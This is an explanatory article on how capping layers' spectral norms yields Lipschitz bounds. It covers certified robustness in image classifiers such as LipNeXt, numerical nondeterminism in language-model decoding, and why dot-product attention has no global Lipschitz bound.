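# Spectral-norm constraints on network layers and output stability in large language models

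## Spectral norms, Lipschitz bounds and what counts as a small change to text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every candidate for the next piece of text. The network represents the text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through many layers. Most layers multiply the vectors by a matrix of weights, the numbers adjusted in training. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. The argument for constraining it is that if the norm is small in every layer, a slight change to the input cannot grow much as it passes through the network, so the output stays close to what it was.

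The argument predates language models. A little over a decade ago, researchers found that imperceptible changes to an image could change the label a classifier gave it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews the networks that other researchers have since designed with a built-in limit on sensitivity. For transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, the hoped-for benefits are broader. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) mentions steadier training, privacy and low-precision arithmetic as well as robustness to tampered inputs. Whether capping spectral norms delivers any of these benefits for text depends a good deal on what counts as a small disturbance and which output one considers.

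### How far a matrix can stretch a vector

Take the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and it sends (1, −1) to itself. These two perpendicular directions are the matrix's principal directions, and the stretching factors along them, 3 and 1, are its singular values. Every other direction falls somewhere between: (1, 0) goes to (2, 1), a stretch of √5, or about 2.24. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3, even though no entry of the matrix exceeds 2. (Most matrices also rotate what they stretch, which makes no difference to the lengths.)

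The same factor limits how far the output can move when the input changes. Moving the input from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.1), a shift of length 0.14, moves the output from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.3), a shift of length 0.42. No other input shift of the same length would move the output further.

Mathematicians state this for functions in general. A number L is a Lipschitz bound for a function f if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

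for every pair of inputs x and y, where the double bars stand for length. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant, and for multiplication by a matrix it equals the spectral norm. A bound that holds for all inputs is global. A local bound holds only near a given input or inside some stated region, and plenty of harmless-looking functions have nothing better. The function x² gets steeper for ever, so it has no global bound, but between −1 and 1 the number 2 will do, and between −10 and 10 one needs 20.

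The nonlinear functions between a network's matrices also have Lipschitz constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give 1 for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. For softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, they prove a constant of 1/2, where earlier literature had given 1. None of these functions amplifies changes much, so nearly all the stretching in a plain network comes from the matrices.

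Ordinary length is an awkward measure for networks because it grows with the number of entries. A vector of 4,096 ones, for example, has length 64. The RMS (root mean square) norm divides the length by the square root of the number of entries, so that vector has an RMS norm of 1. The matching measure for a matrix is the RMS-to-RMS norm, which Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, write as √(d_in/d_out) times the spectral norm, where d_in and d_out are the numbers of input and output entries. If this norm is 1, the matrix cannot increase the typical size of an entry. This allows a spectral norm of 2 for a matrix that widens vectors from 1,024 entries to 4,096, but only 1/2 for the matrix that narrows them again.

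The scaling goes back to *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023), which used it for a different purpose, to keep a network's internal representations developing during training at any width. It does not make a whole network appear more stable than the spectral norm does. The factors for widening and narrowing cancel, so the product over all the layers is the same in either measure if the first and last vectors have equal width.

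### What happens over many layers

The Lipschitz bounds of successive layers multiply. If one layer has a bound of L₁ and the next a bound of L₂, a change of size e has size at most L₁e after the first layer and L₂L₁e after the second. Ten layers with a bound of 2 allow a change to grow by a factor of up to 1,024. A bound of 1 per layer prevents any growth, which is why it is by far the most common target among the designs that Brau and colleagues survey.

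The product can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies a vector's first entry by 2 and its second by 0.5, and the next layer multiplies the first entry by 0.5 and the second by 2. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the rule gives a bound of 4. But together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only when the direction that one layer stretches most is also, after that layer is applied, the direction that the next layer stretches most. In this example the two directions are perpendicular. Brau and colleagues call the layer-by-layer estimate "overly pessimistic" for ordinary trained networks. Better estimates exist, but computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so in practice people use upper bounds, some looser than others.

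The product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate how sensitive a network is to changes in its input, but it cannot underestimate it. A small product therefore proves that the network is stable, while a large one may mean either that the network is unstable or that the bound is loose.

Residual connections make large products hard to avoid. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, giving x + block(x). If the block has a bound of L, the sum has a bound of 1 + L, because the changes in x and block(x) may point the same way. With L = 1, 24 blocks in a row have a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million, while a plain chain of 24 layers with the same L has a bound of 1. As Newhouse and colleagues point out, a block that copies its input doubles the signal, so 24 such blocks would actually multiply a disturbance by 17 million. A block that returns the negative of its input also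 has L = 1, but it wipes the signal out. The bound is the same in both cases because it depends on the size of the stretch and not its direction. With L = 0.1, the bound for 24 blocks falls to about 10.

### From text to scores

Before a transformer processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. These may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up each token's vector in an embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The rest of the model works on the resulting grid of numbers, which has one row for each position in the text.

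The grid then goes through the model's layers, each of which has two blocks. The attention block lets positions exchange information. It multiplies each position's row by three weight matrices to get three vectors, the query, the key and the value. It then takes the dot products of each position's query with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the results into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The feed-forward block treats each position separately, applying a widening matrix, a nonlinear function and then a narrowing matrix. Both blocks normally have a residual connection around them, so a twelve-layer model has 24 residual blocks. Normalization layers, usually one before each block, rescale each row to a standard size. At the end, one more matrix turns the last row into logits, the scores for each possible next token.

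The multiplication rule works for matrices and feed-forward blocks but not for attention, which multiplies the input by itself, much as x² does, and so has no global bound. Normalization divides a vector by its own size, so it magnifies changes to small vectors. Around a vector with an RMS norm of 0.01, a disturbance can come out 100 times larger. Implementations add a tiny constant to the average square before taking the root to avoid division by zero, which also gives normalization a finite global bound. With the common choice of 0.00001, this bound is about 316 for each normalization layer before any learned scaling, which is too large to be useful when multiplied over a few dozen layers.

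### Three places where a change can enter

The spectral argument applies directly when a small vector is added to each embedding. An attacker with access to the model's internals can do this deliberately, and rounding the embedding table to fewer digits has the same effect unintentionally. The input and output are both vectors, and the shift can be arbitrarily small. If the network has a Lipschitz bound of L, a shift of 0.001 moves the logits by at most 0.001 L.

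People who type text cannot make an arbitrarily small change to a model's input. When they replace a character or a word, the model looks up a different row of the embedding table, and the size of the change depends on the table. If every embedding has an RMS norm of 1, two of them are at most 2 apart, and about 1.41 apart if they are perpendicular. These distances are of the same order as the embeddings themselves. The logits of a network with a Lipschitz bound of 10 might therefore change by as much as 20. The guarantee still holds, but the input change is no longer small.

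The size of a change to a text also depends on how the changes at each position are combined. Newhouse and colleagues use the largest change at any single position, so replacing one token can count as much as replacing every token.

A typing error can also change the number of tokens in a text. A misspelt word may not be in the vocabulary as a single token, in which case the tokenizer splits it into two or three pieces and every later token shifts position. The two texts then become matrices with different numbers of rows, so the expression x − y in the definition of a Lipschitz bound is undefined. The definition needs another measure of distance, such as the number of edits, which certified text classifiers use.

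The third thing that can change is a weight. A training step changes the weights slightly, as does storing them with fewer bits, and some methods for protecting private training data add noise to them on purpose. An AI company's post on weight constraints, Thinking Machines Lab's *Modular Manifolds*, gives the inequality for a single matrix W that changes by ΔW while its input x stays fixed:

‖(W + ΔW)x − Wx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖x‖

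Here ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm of the change; the spectral norm of W itself does not appear. The weights' own norms matter in the later layers, which receive this layer's altered output as input. Newhouse and colleagues note that a network's sensitivity to the weights in an early part depends on how sensitive the later part is to its inputs. If ΔW has an RMS-to-RMS norm of 0.01 and x has an RMS norm of 1, the layer's output moves by at most 0.01. If the rest of the network has a Lipschitz bound of 1,000, the final output could move by as much as 10.

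The inequality also needs a limit on the size of x. Normalization layers provide one, so they help when the weights change, even though they spoil the bound for changed inputs. Small spectral norms therefore help with altered weights only if activations are also limited, and they matter for altered text only through the distances in the embedding table.

### From steady logits to steady text

The user of a language model sees text, and getting there from logits takes one more step, which behaves very differently from the ones before it. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the model gives that token the probability

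P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution; *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses this form. Random sampling draws the next token according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding, which people describe as temperature zero, always takes the token with the highest logit.

Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so at temperature T the map from logits to probabilities has a constant of 1/(2T). At T = 1 this is 0.5, so small changes in the logits cause only small changes in the probabilities. At T = 0.1 it is 5, and it grows without limit as T approaches zero. Greedy decoding is the limiting case, where the output depends discontinuously on the logits. Brau and colleagues explain that the same is true of classifiers, whose scores can satisfy a Lipschitz condition but whose decisions cannot, because the winning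 class switches abruptly at a boundary.

Greedy decoding picks the same token if no change within the allowed size can close the gap between the two highest logits. Certificates for image classifiers use this comparison. A bound on the logits is therefore not informative by itself. Dividing all the logits by 1,000 reduces both the bound and the gaps by that factor, so greedy decoding picks the same tokens as before. The RMS norm can also obscure a much larger change in a single logit, because it averages over the whole vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, an RMS change of 0.001 in the logits allows one logit to change by 0.22 if the others stay the same.

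Rounding alone can change which token a model chooses when the top two logits are close. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on twelve hardware configurations, which differed in the type and number of GPUs and in how many prompts were processed at once. The prompts and weights stayed the same, so the only disturbance was rounding, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. At one point where two runs diverged, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between their logits went from about 0.125 in favour of "know" to almost zero in favour of "have". Both runs used the 16-bit number format bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding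 step would be enough to close the gap for logits in that range.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such numerical noise causes significant variation in token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less in those near 0 or 1. This pattern is expected from softmax, because a small shift d in one token's logit changes its probability p by roughly p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d when p is 0.5 and about 0.01d when p is 0.99.

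After a rounding error flips the chosen token, the difference between the two runs compounds, because the model appends that token to the text and computes the next logits from the longer text. The rounding error has become a replaced token, with a full-sized jump in the embeddings. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and either "eggs" or "butter". The two words score almost equally, but the rest of the recipe has to fit whichever one is chosen. A Lipschitz bound on the logits for a fixed text does not limit this divergence, because the two runs no longer have the same text.

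Random sampling makes the change at each token less abrupt, but changes still accumulate over the answer. If a small change to the prompt alters the sampled token only once in a hundred tokens, even when both runs use the same random numbers, the chance that two 500-token answers match throughout is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

How much this matters depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations, compared with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at such length, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points in bfloat16. Neither model had a cap on its spectral norms, so the experiments do not show what effect a cap would have, but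 they do show that a small change in the logits can be enough to change the text. The text can also change without changing the final answer. On MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, the length of the DeepSeek model's answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of nearly 2,800 tokens, while its accuracy varied by about one percentage point.

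## Image classifiers, where layer-by-layer bounds were first made to work

Image classifiers avoid most of the difficulties of text. The input is already a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel, and someone can change all of them slightly at once. The network makes one decision per image and does not take its own output as input.

Image classifiers are also where researchers first noticed the problem. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier with a computed change to its input, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image networks. As Brau and colleagues recount, Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation by treating the network as a chain of operations and bounding how much each one could amplify a change. The bounds were very large, which suggested building networks whose bounds are small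 by design.

Most image networks use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image. A convolution is multiplication by a very large matrix that repeats the kernel's entries, so it has a spectral norm. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes an early shortcut that rearranged the kernel into a small matrix and used that matrix's spectral norm instead. The two norms can differ. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1) adds each entry to its neighbour. Written as a one-row matrix, the kernel has norm √2, about 1.41, but the convolution turns a row of ones into a row of twos, so the layer's spectral norm is 2.

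### Enforcing the cap during training

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss. For a weight matrix W the penalty is

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where β sets the strength, I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² here means the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when all of W's singular values equal 1. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal, which means that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. With the right step size, one gradient step on the penalty replaces each singular value σ with 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, then 0.999.

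During training, though, every step on the classification loss moves the singular values of W away from 1 again, and there is time for only a few corrective steps in between. The singular values end up close to 1 but not exactly 1, so the penalty alone does not guarantee any particular bound.

A reparameterization can keep a layer's spectral norm under a cap during training. The optimizer adjusts a free matrix V, and the layer uses a function of V whose spectral norm cannot exceed the cap. Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image generators, divides V by its spectral norm. Power iteration estimates that norm with little computation. It multiplies a starting vector by V and then by V's transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that V stretches most, so the length of V times the vector approaches the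 spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose spectral norm is 3, the vector (1, 0) gives an initial estimate of 2.236. One round improves it to 2.984 and a second to 2.9998.

Spectral normalization shrinks every direction by the same factor. If a matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, they become 1 and 1/3, and ten such layers can shrink part of the signal by a factor of 59,049. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny instead uses a spectral cap, which lowers the 3 to 1 and leaves the 1 unchanged. Because the weights change little between training steps, the algorithm can track the largest singular value with one round of power iteration per step, and it applies the cap every hundred steps.

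Other reparameterizations always produce an orthogonal matrix. One takes the matrix exponential of V − Vᵀ, which is orthogonal for any V. These methods slow training because the network has to compute the orthogonal matrix, and differentiate through that computation, at every step.

One can avoid this by starting with orthogonal matrices and letting the optimizer move only among them. In two dimensions, an angle describes each rotation, so an update only needs to change the angle, whereas adding an ordinary gradient to the matrix's four entries would usually make it stretch some vectors. In higher dimensions, the optimizer discards the part of the gradient that would stretch vectors and turns the rest into a small rotation, which it multiplies into W. This is called manifold optimization because the set of orthogonal matrices is a manifold. Apart from numerical error, the layer's bound stays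 at exactly 1 throughout training.

Orthogonal matrices also remove much of the slack in the multiplication rule. They stretch every direction by a factor of exactly 1, so no slack arises from successive matrices stretching different directions the most. Any remaining slack comes from the nonlinear functions between them.

### From a bound to a certificate

If a whole network has a Lipschitz bound of L, changing an image by a Euclidean distance r moves the logits by at most Lr. To tell whether the prediction can change, we also need to know how much that movement could narrow the margin.

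The gap between the winning logit and any other is the dot product of the logits with a vector that has a 1 for the winner, a −1 for the competitor and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the gap changes by at most √2 · L · r. In the worst case the winner's logit falls by Lr/√2 and the competitor's rises by the same amount. The winner therefore stays ahead at every distance below

radius = margin / (L√2)

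With a margin of 3 and L = 10, the radius is 3/14.14, or about 0.21. At that distance the logits can move by up to 2.12, just enough to erase the margin by lowering the top logit by 1.5 and raising the runner-up's by 1.5. Every other class starts at least as far behind, so none can overtake the top class at a smaller distance.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.21 is enough to change one colour value in one pixel by 54 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or every value in a 32-by-32 colour image by about one level. The network produces the logits anyway, so a certificate takes almost no extra computation once L is known.

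Neither L nor the margin is very informative alone. Dividing the logits by 10, for instance, would make this network 1-Lipschitz but also shrink its margin to 0.3, so the radius would still be 0.21.

A large margin can also be misleading. Brau and colleagues describe an image from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, classified it with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which was enough to certify its prediction within a distance of 0.24, more than three times as far.

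Fixing L does affect training, because an unconstrained network can reduce the usual loss just by scaling up its logits, which does nothing for robustness. If L is fixed at 1, the only way to widen the margins is to move the decision boundaries away from the training images. Researchers encourage this by subtracting √2 · L · ε from the correct class's logit before computing the loss, where ε is the target radius. The correct class's original logit must then exceed every other logit by at least that much to stay on top after the subtraction. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a common target, the amount subtracted is 0.2.

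The temperature in the loss also affects how wide the margins become. A margin of 0.34 between two classes gives the higher-scoring class a probability of only 58% at a temperature of 1, so the loss stays high and training continues to widen the margin. At a temperature of 0.1 the probability is already 97%, so a wider margin would reduce the loss very little. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy.

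A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, so if a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees the same mistake on every image within the certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least ε. The true share of predictions that are correct and stable may be higher, because the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

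The proof also depends on an accurate L. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. If every matrix in a 50-layer network had a norm of 3 and the program estimated 2.984, the radius would be about 30% too large. Other methods avoid this by approaching the norm from above. Brau and colleagues also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the published code of a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, despite adversarial examples within that distance.

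Randomized smoothing provides a certificate without capping the layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two leading classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under it, the certified radius is (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)), where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The method works with any classifier, whatever its spectral norms, because the averaging limits how fast the vote can change. But it needs thousands of passes through the network per image, and the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong.

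### LipNeXt and the price in accuracy

For years the main objection to capped networks was that they did not scale. Most had no more than 32 million parameters, and their accuracy dropped sharply on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained capped networks of up to 2 billion parameters and claimed the best results as of January 2026 on nearly every measure they used.

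A LipNeXt block performs a short series of operations, none of which can increase the distance between two inputs:

1. It adds a learned value for each position in the image.
2. It multiplies the channels at each position (the list of numbers that describes that part of the image) by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, some up, some down, some left and some right.
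4. It undoes R and multiplies by another orthogonal matrix.
5. It adds a constant to each channel, then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest alone.

The shift replaces convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution treats each channel separately and wraps around at the image's edges, it preserves all distances only when its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only moves the image, possibly reversing its sign, so there is nothing to learn in the kernel. The shift is still essential because nothing else moves information between positions. Removing it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%. The blocks have no residual connections, which would raise the bound above 1, and no normalization layers.

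Manifold optimization keeps the matrices orthogonal. Each update requires the exponential of a matrix A, which is slow to compute exactly, but the updates in large networks are small enough that the first few terms of its power series suffice. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, I + A + A²/2 stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. These errors build up over thousands of steps, so the program resets all the singular values to 1 after each pass through the training data.

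The table gives some of the results. Accuracy is in percent, and the 512-million-parameter networks also trained on artificial images from a generative model.

| Test set | Parameters | Radius ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 36/255 | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
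| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 36/255 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows 1,296 colour values to change by one brightness level each, fewer than half the values in a CIFAR image and under 1% of those in a 224-by-224 photograph. Tripling the radius lowers the largest CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy from 81.7% to 55.8%.

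Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each radius, so the last two rows show how accuracy falls as the guarantee gets stronger. Raising the radius about sevenfold, from 36/255 to 1, lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points and nearly halved certified accuracy. They compare LipNeXt only with other certified networks, so their results do not measure the full gap to an unconstrained classifier of the same size.

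Size also explains much of LipNeXt's lead over earlier certified networks. At a radius of 1, the earlier network used for comparison had 51 million parameters and a certified accuracy of 14.2%. At 36/255, an earlier design called BRONet reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and extra artificial images, while LipNeXt reached 41.2% with 2 billion parameters and no extra images. Unlike earlier designs, LipNeXt keeps improving as it grows, though making it deeper stopped helping after about 64 layers. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, a sixteenfold increase in parameters, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

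More training data also helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. It is less clear how much the constraint itself reduces accuracy. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Their proof covers functions that output a single number, not classifiers with a logit for each class, and it does not establish whether training would find the right weights.

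### When smaller weights do not make a steadier network

LipNeXt's certificates are valid because every operation in the network satisfies the bound. Capping only the weight matrices can achieve much less, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found with networks that use batch normalization. A batch normalization layer usually follows a convolution. During training, it subtracts each channel's average over a batch of images, divides by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies by a learned factor. After training, it uses stored averages and deviations, which makes it a linear layer plus a constant, so it also has a spectral norm. With tighter caps on the convolutions, the batch normalization layers had larger spectral norms.

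This is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a channel's values have a standard deviation of 4, so that batch normalization divides them by 4. If someone divides the convolution's weights by 4, the standard deviation falls to 1 and batch normalization divides by 1 instead. The convolution's norm is a quarter of what it was, the normalization layer's is four times as large, and the output is the same. In general, for any positive number c,

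normalize(cWx) = normalize(Wx)

apart from the effect of the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This property is called scale invariance, and the normalization layers in transformers have it too. It means that one can make the spectral norm of W as small as one likes without changing the function that the two layers compute together. A spectral cap is not a pure rescaling, because it lowers some singular values and not others, so it does change the function. But it also reduces the spread of the layer's outputs, and normalization reverses that part of the effect.

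Robustness therefore depends on the combined norm of the convolution and the normalization layer. Capping each layer's norm separately gives a valid but possibly very loose bound, and may restrict the network more than necessary. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny recommends treating the pair as a single linear layer and capping its norm.

Even without normalization, a cap can work against the purpose of an ensemble, which combines several networks in the hope that an image that fools one will not fool the others. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks without batch normalization. As the cap got tighter, each network became more robust by itself, but an attack that fooled one was more likely to fool the rest. The Lipschitz bound offers a possible reason. If two networks' losses both have a Lipschitz bound of L, moving the images by up to ε can widen the difference between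 their average losses by at most 2Lε. When L is small, networks that perform similarly on the original images must therefore perform similarly on the attacked ones. Because this is only an upper limit, it makes the result plausible but doesn't prove that the cap caused it.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests in a different way whether weight norms predict robustness. In adversarial training, an attack program alters each image to raise the loss, and the network learns from the altered image. This often makes networks harder to fool, but it gives no certificate, so researchers can measure robustness only against the attacks they try. The paper compares Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a bounded spectral norm, with two standard optimizers, SGD and AdamW.

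Muon combined with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, limits how large a matrix's spectral norm can grow. With the settings in these experiments, the limit was about 2,200. The largest norms Yan and colleagues measured, across three networks and all three optimizers, were between about 1 and 55. A chain of five layers at the limit would have a Lipschitz bound of around 5 × 10¹⁶, and they say that their theorem is not a usable certificate.

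They measured robustness as the share of test images the network still classified correctly under three kinds of attack. One kind limited the largest change to any value, another the sum of the changes, and the third their Euclidean length. The attacks allowed much larger changes than LipNeXt's certificates cover. One could alter every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels, a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, which is about twelve times the certificates' 36/255.

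After training against two of these attacks, PreActResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters, withstood all three on 40.4% of images with SGD, 39.3% with Muon and 36.5% with AdamW. AdamW did worst despite producing the smallest spectral norms. The standard version of this network uses batch normalization, so scale invariance may partly explain the result. Yan and colleagues point instead to the balance between singular values. The ratio of the largest to the smallest, averaged over the layers, was about 5 with SGD and Muon and about 50 with AdamW. This is a correlation across only three optimizers and could have other causes.

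The ranking also depended on the network. On a much larger one with 193 million parameters, Muon came first with 39.2%, against 36.5% for SGD and 34.7% for AdamW. Muon reached that figure at its best point in training but had dropped to 11.1% by the end. On ImageNet, where Yan and colleagues tested 2,000 images, SGD led with 20.2%, followed by Muon with 16.2% and AdamW with 2.5%. They had tuned Muon only lightly for ImageNet and do not rule out a better result there.

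## Dot-product attention, which capped weights alone do not bound

The certificates for image classifiers rely on the multiplication rule, which needs a Lipschitz bound for every operation in the network. Dot-product attention, the usual kind in language models, has no such bound. Unless its weight matrices are set to zero, even tight caps on them leave some inputs where a tiny change to one token moves the output thousands or millions of times as far. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves this, and the one-dimensional case shows the whole argument.

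### A token at zero

An attention block usually runs several heads side by side, each with its own weight matrices, and combines their outputs with one more matrix. A single head computes

Attn(X) = P · X · W_V, where P = softmax(X W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √d)

Here X has one row for each of the N tokens. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax acts on each row separately, so row i of P holds the attention weights from position i to every position, and these weights add up to 1.

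Now let every token be a single number, x₁ to x_N. Take W_V = 1 and write a for the query weight times the key weight. The output at position i is a weighted average of the tokens:

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = exp(a xᵢxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a xᵢxₖ)

The proof uses the rate at which fᵢ changes with xᵢ. This rate is one entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of each output's rate of change with respect to each input. The spectral norm of the Jacobian at a point is the local Lipschitz constant there, so if a single entry can grow without limit, there is no global Lipschitz bound.

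The number xᵢ affects fᵢ in three ways. As a value in the average, it contributes Pᵢᵢ to the rate. As a key, it contributes a term proportional to xᵢ. Through its role as the query, raising it by a small amount h raises the score of token j by a·h·xⱼ, and softmax then changes that token's weight by Pᵢⱼ · a·h·(xⱼ − fᵢ). Multiplying each weight change by xⱼ and summing gives a·h times the variance of the tokens under the weights Pᵢⱼ.

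Set xᵢ to zero. Every score in row i is then zero, whatever the other tokens are, so each token has weight 1/N. The key term vanishes, which leaves

rate = 1/N + a · Var(x₁, …, x_N)

With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, 1 and −1, the variance is 2/3 and the rate is exactly 1. With 0, 10 and −10, the variance is 66.7 and the rate is 67. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 then moves its output from 0 to 0.67. With 0, 100 and −100 the rate is about 6,667. (In a model that reads from left to right, the token at zero has to come last, but the calculation is the same.)

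All the weights in this example equal 1, so a cap of 1 on every spectral norm changes nothing. With a tighter cap, larger tokens can still produce the same rate. If the cap lowers a to 0.01, the tokens 0, 100 and −100 give a rate of 67 again. The high rate comes from the variance, in which the other tokens appear twice. As keys they determine how strongly the scores react to the query, and as values they determine how far a shift in the attention weights moves the average. Capping spectral norms limits how much the matrices enlarge the tokens, but not how large or spread out the tokens already are.

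Kim and colleagues extend the proof to vectors and to several heads, for any nonzero weight matrices and all the common norms. Adding constants to the queries and keys does not bound the Jacobian. They also searched by computer for inputs that maximize the Jacobian's norm, and the norm kept growing.

However, the output changes steeply only over narrow ranges of input. A weighted average stays within the range of its values, so with tokens at 10 and −10 the output can move by at most 20. It has already reached about 9.5 when the first token is at 0.3. When the first token is at 1, nearly all the weight is on the token at 10, and the output's rate of change has fallen from 67 to about 0.009.

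### Attention scored by distance

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with the squared distance between query and key. The weights become proportional to

exp(−‖xᵢW_Q − xⱼW_K‖² / √d)

A token far from xᵢ now gets almost no weight, so it adds almost nothing to the variance. In the three-token example with all weights equal to 1, the rate is 1.42 for the tokens 0, 1 and −1, and 1.00 for 0, 10 and −10.

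This works only if W_Q and W_K are the same matrix. Each token is then at distance zero from its own key, so it gives itself more weight than any distant token. If instead the query weight is 1 and the key weight is −1, two tokens t and −3t have keys −t and 3t. The first token's query is t, which is 2t away from both keys, so each token gets half the weight however large t is. The variance of the tokens under these weights is 4t², which grows without bound. The proof also requires an extra multiplication by W_QW_Qᵀ/√d in each head, which Kim and colleagues consider nearly harmless because the freely trained matrix W_V follows it.

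The bound now depends on the weights and the number of tokens, N, but not on the size of the token vectors. It grows roughly as log N if one measures changes by their largest single entry, and as √N log N if one measures the Euclidean length of the whole grid. For 64-dimensional heads, the factor that depends on N rises from about 18 at 1,000 tokens to 42 at a million under the first measure, and from about 74 to 5,400 under the second.

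To see how much the change hurts performance, Kim and colleagues trained small models to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The table gives their test loss, the average negative log-probability of the true next character, with a fixed learning rate. The version in the bottom row divides each attention block by its bound, so that the block cannot enlarge a change in its input.

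| Attention | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers | 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.032 | 1.017 | 1.025 | failed | failed | failed |
| Distance | 1.168 | 1.040 | 1.024 | 1.019 | 1.008 | 1.027 | 1.034 |
| Distance, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.135 | 1.079 | 1.072 | 1.060 | 1.029 | 1.031 |

Distance-based attention did slightly worse than dot-product attention in shallow models, but it trained at depths where the dot product failed, and its best loss was a little lower. Dividing by the bound hurt performance more, and that version needed 16 layers to match the dot product with four. In separate runs with a tuned learning-rate schedule, switching to distances made almost no difference by itself, and using one matrix for both queries and keys made performance slightly worse.

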